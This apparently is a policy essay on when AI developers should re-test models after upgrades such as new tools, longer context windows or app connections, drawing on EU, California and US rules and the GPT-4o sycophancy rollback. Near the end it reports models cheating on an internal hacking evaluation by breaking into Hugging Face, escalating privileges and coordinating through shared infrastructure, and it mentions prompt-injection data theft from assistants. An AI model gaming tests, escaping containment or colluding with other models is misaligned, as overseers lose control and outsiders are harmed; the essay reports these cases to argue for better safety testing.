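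Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to assess a model fully before putting it on the market, and again in certain later circumstances. They also promise lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. The suggested triggers include changes in who can use the model, how much computing it uses to answer, and its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide how much risk is acceptable but must set the limit in advance, which stops them from adjusting it to fit a disappointing result.

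California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to qualify. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, though they can choose which tests to run. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and National Law Review lists the reporting duty among those already in effect.

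The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST released as a second draft. It treats how developers build a model into applications as part of the misuse risk, and its objectives include measuring and reducing that risk before deployment.

Would these rules and policies lead to a new evaluation when a developer upgrades an existing model?

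| Rule or policy | New tool | Longer context window |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only if it makes the model significantly more capable | Only if it makes the model significantly more capable |
| Google | Unclear if the model itself hasn't changed | Only if both conditions hold |
| OpenAI | Yes, if it materially increases severe risk | Only if it materially changes abilities or severe risk |
| EU code | Probably a light test, depending on the company's triggers | Possibly a light test, since long inputs take more computing |
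| SB 53 | Depends on the developer's definition | Depends on the developer's definition |
| US guidance | Fits its aims, but no duty | Fits its aims, but no duty |

The type of harm matters as much as the type of upgrade. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI uses a similar scale. EchoLeak could have exposed a company's confidential files without coming near that threshold. Connecting an assistant to email can therefore create a serious risk for its users without triggering a catastrophic-risk review. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, so a model repeating dangerous passages from Wikipedia wouldn't count.

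### Releases with and without a safety report

OpenAI has published separate safety reports for Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent. The deep research report shows how often the product mishandled private information before and after OpenAI added safeguards. Anthropic's documentation for Claude's file-creation feature warned users about data theft, but customers can't learn from such a warning how often attacks succeed or whether the defences help.

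A company may still have tested a feature without publishing the results. Anthropic has proposed that developers update their published safety reports when they substantially modify a model. The effect of that rule, like that of SB 53, would depend largely on what counts as substantial.

An OpenAI update from 2025 shows how a seemingly minor change can go wrong. On 25 April the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

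That May, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automated tests had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went ahead. It hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

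OpenAI initially said that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together caused the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Sycophancy is a fault in a model's behaviour rather than a form of misuse, but the episode matters for both sides of the argument about routine testing. A rule requiring tests only for changes the developer considered important might not have covered this update. Even testing every change would not have caught the sycophancy unless one of the tests measured it.

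### Why test upgrades that look harmless?

Developers can't always tell in advance which upgrades will weaken a model's refusals. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing harmful requests when it worked as an agent, and the format of its tool descriptions seems to be part of the reason. Few people would expect brackets and labelled fields to affect safety. Developers could detect such effects by comparing how often the model refuses harmful requests with and without each upgrade.

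Routine testing would also begin to show how often upgrades create offsetting risks. Because outsiders now hear mostly about the failures, developers would also have to publish the results for upgrades that caused no trouble.

The obvious objection is cost. If a test costs C and delays an upgrade by d days, each worth B to users, it pays for itself when

q > (C + dB)/H,

where q is the chance that it finds a fault and H is the harm that fixing the fault would prevent. Suppose the test costs $50,000 and takes a week, and that each day's delay leaves users with $20,000 worth of mistakes that the upgrade would have prevented. The total cost is $190,000. If the fault would do $10 million of harm, the test is worthwhile when the chance of finding it is above 1.9%. If the fault would do only $500,000 of harm, that chance has to be above 38%.

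Delay therefore creates its own safety risk, because nurses waiting for a more accurate dose-checking assistant keep using the less accurate one. This is a strong reason not to hold up every upgrade for weeks of expert red-teaming, but a much weaker objection to an automated comparison that runs overnight while engineers finish other work.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluations also vary greatly in the resources they require and how informative they are. It would make little sense to repeat OpenAI's huge automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 every time a developer adds a file format or app connection.

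Companies may also worry that careful testing will put them behind their rivals. Anthropic similarly argues that if one company pauses development to add protections while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument has some force against long delays, but a one-day test gives competitors very little advantage. Legally requiring all large developers to test would reduce that advantage further.

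### Testing combinations without testing all of them

A product with ten optional features has 10 × 9/2 = 45 possible pairs and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of one or more features. At 5,000 test runs per set, testing every set would take more than five million runs.

Software testers use a method that needs fewer tests, called pairwise testing, which covers every on/off combination of each pair of features. Six configurations are enough for ten features. One has every feature off. In the other five, each feature is on in a different set of three configurations. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each feature. Any two of these sets overlap, so every pair of features is on together at least once. The sets also differ, so each feature in a pair is on at least once while the other is off.

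A seventh configuration with every feature on would catch some attacks that need three or more features, such as the theft from Grok. Seven configurations take 35,000 runs at the same rate. Testing only the full set would take even fewer runs, but the result could be falsely reassuring if one feature made the system useless, as very long inputs did to Grok 4 Fast.

If a configuration does badly, testers using this method still have to find out which features are responsible. They also have to include an attack that uses the features together. For example, asking harmful questions to an assistant with code execution, browsing and access to chats wouldn't reveal that a web page could be used to steal those chats.

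### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Testers can only try attacks they know about or can invent, so a clean result may make a developer overconfident. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that few methods exist for judging safeguards under real conditions, and that results from one task may not apply to a similar-looking one.

Part of the answer is for developers to assume that a hostile instruction has already reached the model and test whether any data leaks. Such a test could have exposed the flaw in Grok. It works well for data theft, because developers can identify the ways data could get out, but less well for jailbreaks, because the harmful output is itself the goal.

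Developers can also draw more cautious conclusions. OpenAI treats the results of its capability tests on frontier models as a lower bound, because people may later get more out of a model with better methods. It also records foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk.

The same practice would help with individual features. A reviewer might approve a code sandbox on the condition that the assistant cannot open outside addresses. If another team later added a browser, that condition would no longer hold, and the developer would know to test the two together. This takes almost no effort and reduces the number of combinations that need testing.

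Testers' impressions deserve some weight too. The experts who thought the sycophantic GPT-4o felt slightly off noticed something the automated tests missed. A developer could reasonably delay a release for a day or two to investigate such a concern, even if no test has failed.

### Tests that cause harm

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal hacking evaluation. According to CSIS, they used a previously unknown software flaw, gained higher privileges and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

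OpenAI had an earlier warning. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had accidentally been given impossible tasks some weeks earlier and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

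CSIS adds that other frontier models have escaped from controlled hacking evaluations, and its suggested safeguards include better containment and network controls for such tests.

More testing means more chances for something to go wrong. If each test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting outsiders, and the tests were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 tests did so. This risk is a good reason not to run the most realistic and aggressive test available on every upgrade.

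Most of these comparisons don't require live internet access. A developer can use stored pages to measure whether retrieved documents weaken refusals, and an invented inbox with a fake outside address to measure whether an assistant leaks email. Tests of advanced hacking ability are harder to contain, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Safer tests are also less realistic. A model may behave differently on an imitation website, especially if it recognises that it is being tested. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that imitating real attackers can be too dangerous or unethical, for example if it means making a volatile substance or harming a real person. CSIS argues that testers should disclose these limits along with their scores, and that Congress should fund secure practice networks for hacking tests. Smaller companies would then not have to build their own.

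### Alternatives to testing everything

Testing by risk tier would reserve expensive red-teaming for the changes most likely to cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using the amount of training computation to select models, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its general capability has materially changed. That approach suits a new model that makes fewer coding mistakes, but it would miss a change such as connecting a model to email, which doesn't change the model's general capability.

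A better set of tiers would sort features by what they add. A feature should get an expert review as well as the automated comparison if it brings in outside text, gives the model access to private data, creates a way to send data out, or produces inputs unlike those in the model's safety training. A tool that only converts units could get the automated comparison alone.

Leaving a feature off by default limits how many people it exposes. This works well for something like network access in a code sandbox, which most people don't need for tasks like adding up a spreadsheet. It is a poor way to release an upgrade that makes everyday answers more accurate, because many people never change their settings and would keep getting the worse answers. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a protection that is off by default, so users who need it have to know it exists and turn it on.

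Staged release gives developers time to find problems before everyone has the upgrade. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected companies gave defenders a head start. After withdrawing its sycophantic update, OpenAI said it would let some users opt in to trials before certain releases. But trial users are seldom attackers, and those who tried the sycophantic version liked it. A trial can therefore miss both misuse and harmful behavior that users like.

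Bug bounties bring in people who think more like attackers. Anthropic includes them among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, and aims eventually to have an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Outside researchers have found many of the known ways to steal data from assistants. But bounty rules that excluded model misbehaviour made it harder to report the attacks on Claude's file-creation feature and on Gemini. A bounty for a new feature should cover any result that harms a user, whether the software or the model caused it.

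Monitoring after release can catch attacks that no tester imagined. The EU code requires it, and OpenAI thinks it may be a better defence than pre-release tests against harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway public opinion. But someone may already have suffered harm by the time the developer notices an attack, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, and some data thefts may leave no record.

How much a developer can rely on monitoring depends partly on whether it can undo any harm the model causes. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when to test. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days, but it couldn't take back the advice the model had already given. A company can't recall stolen email. A developer that has released a model's weights can't take back every copy, so those releases need the most testing beforehand,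 even when the upgrade looks routine.
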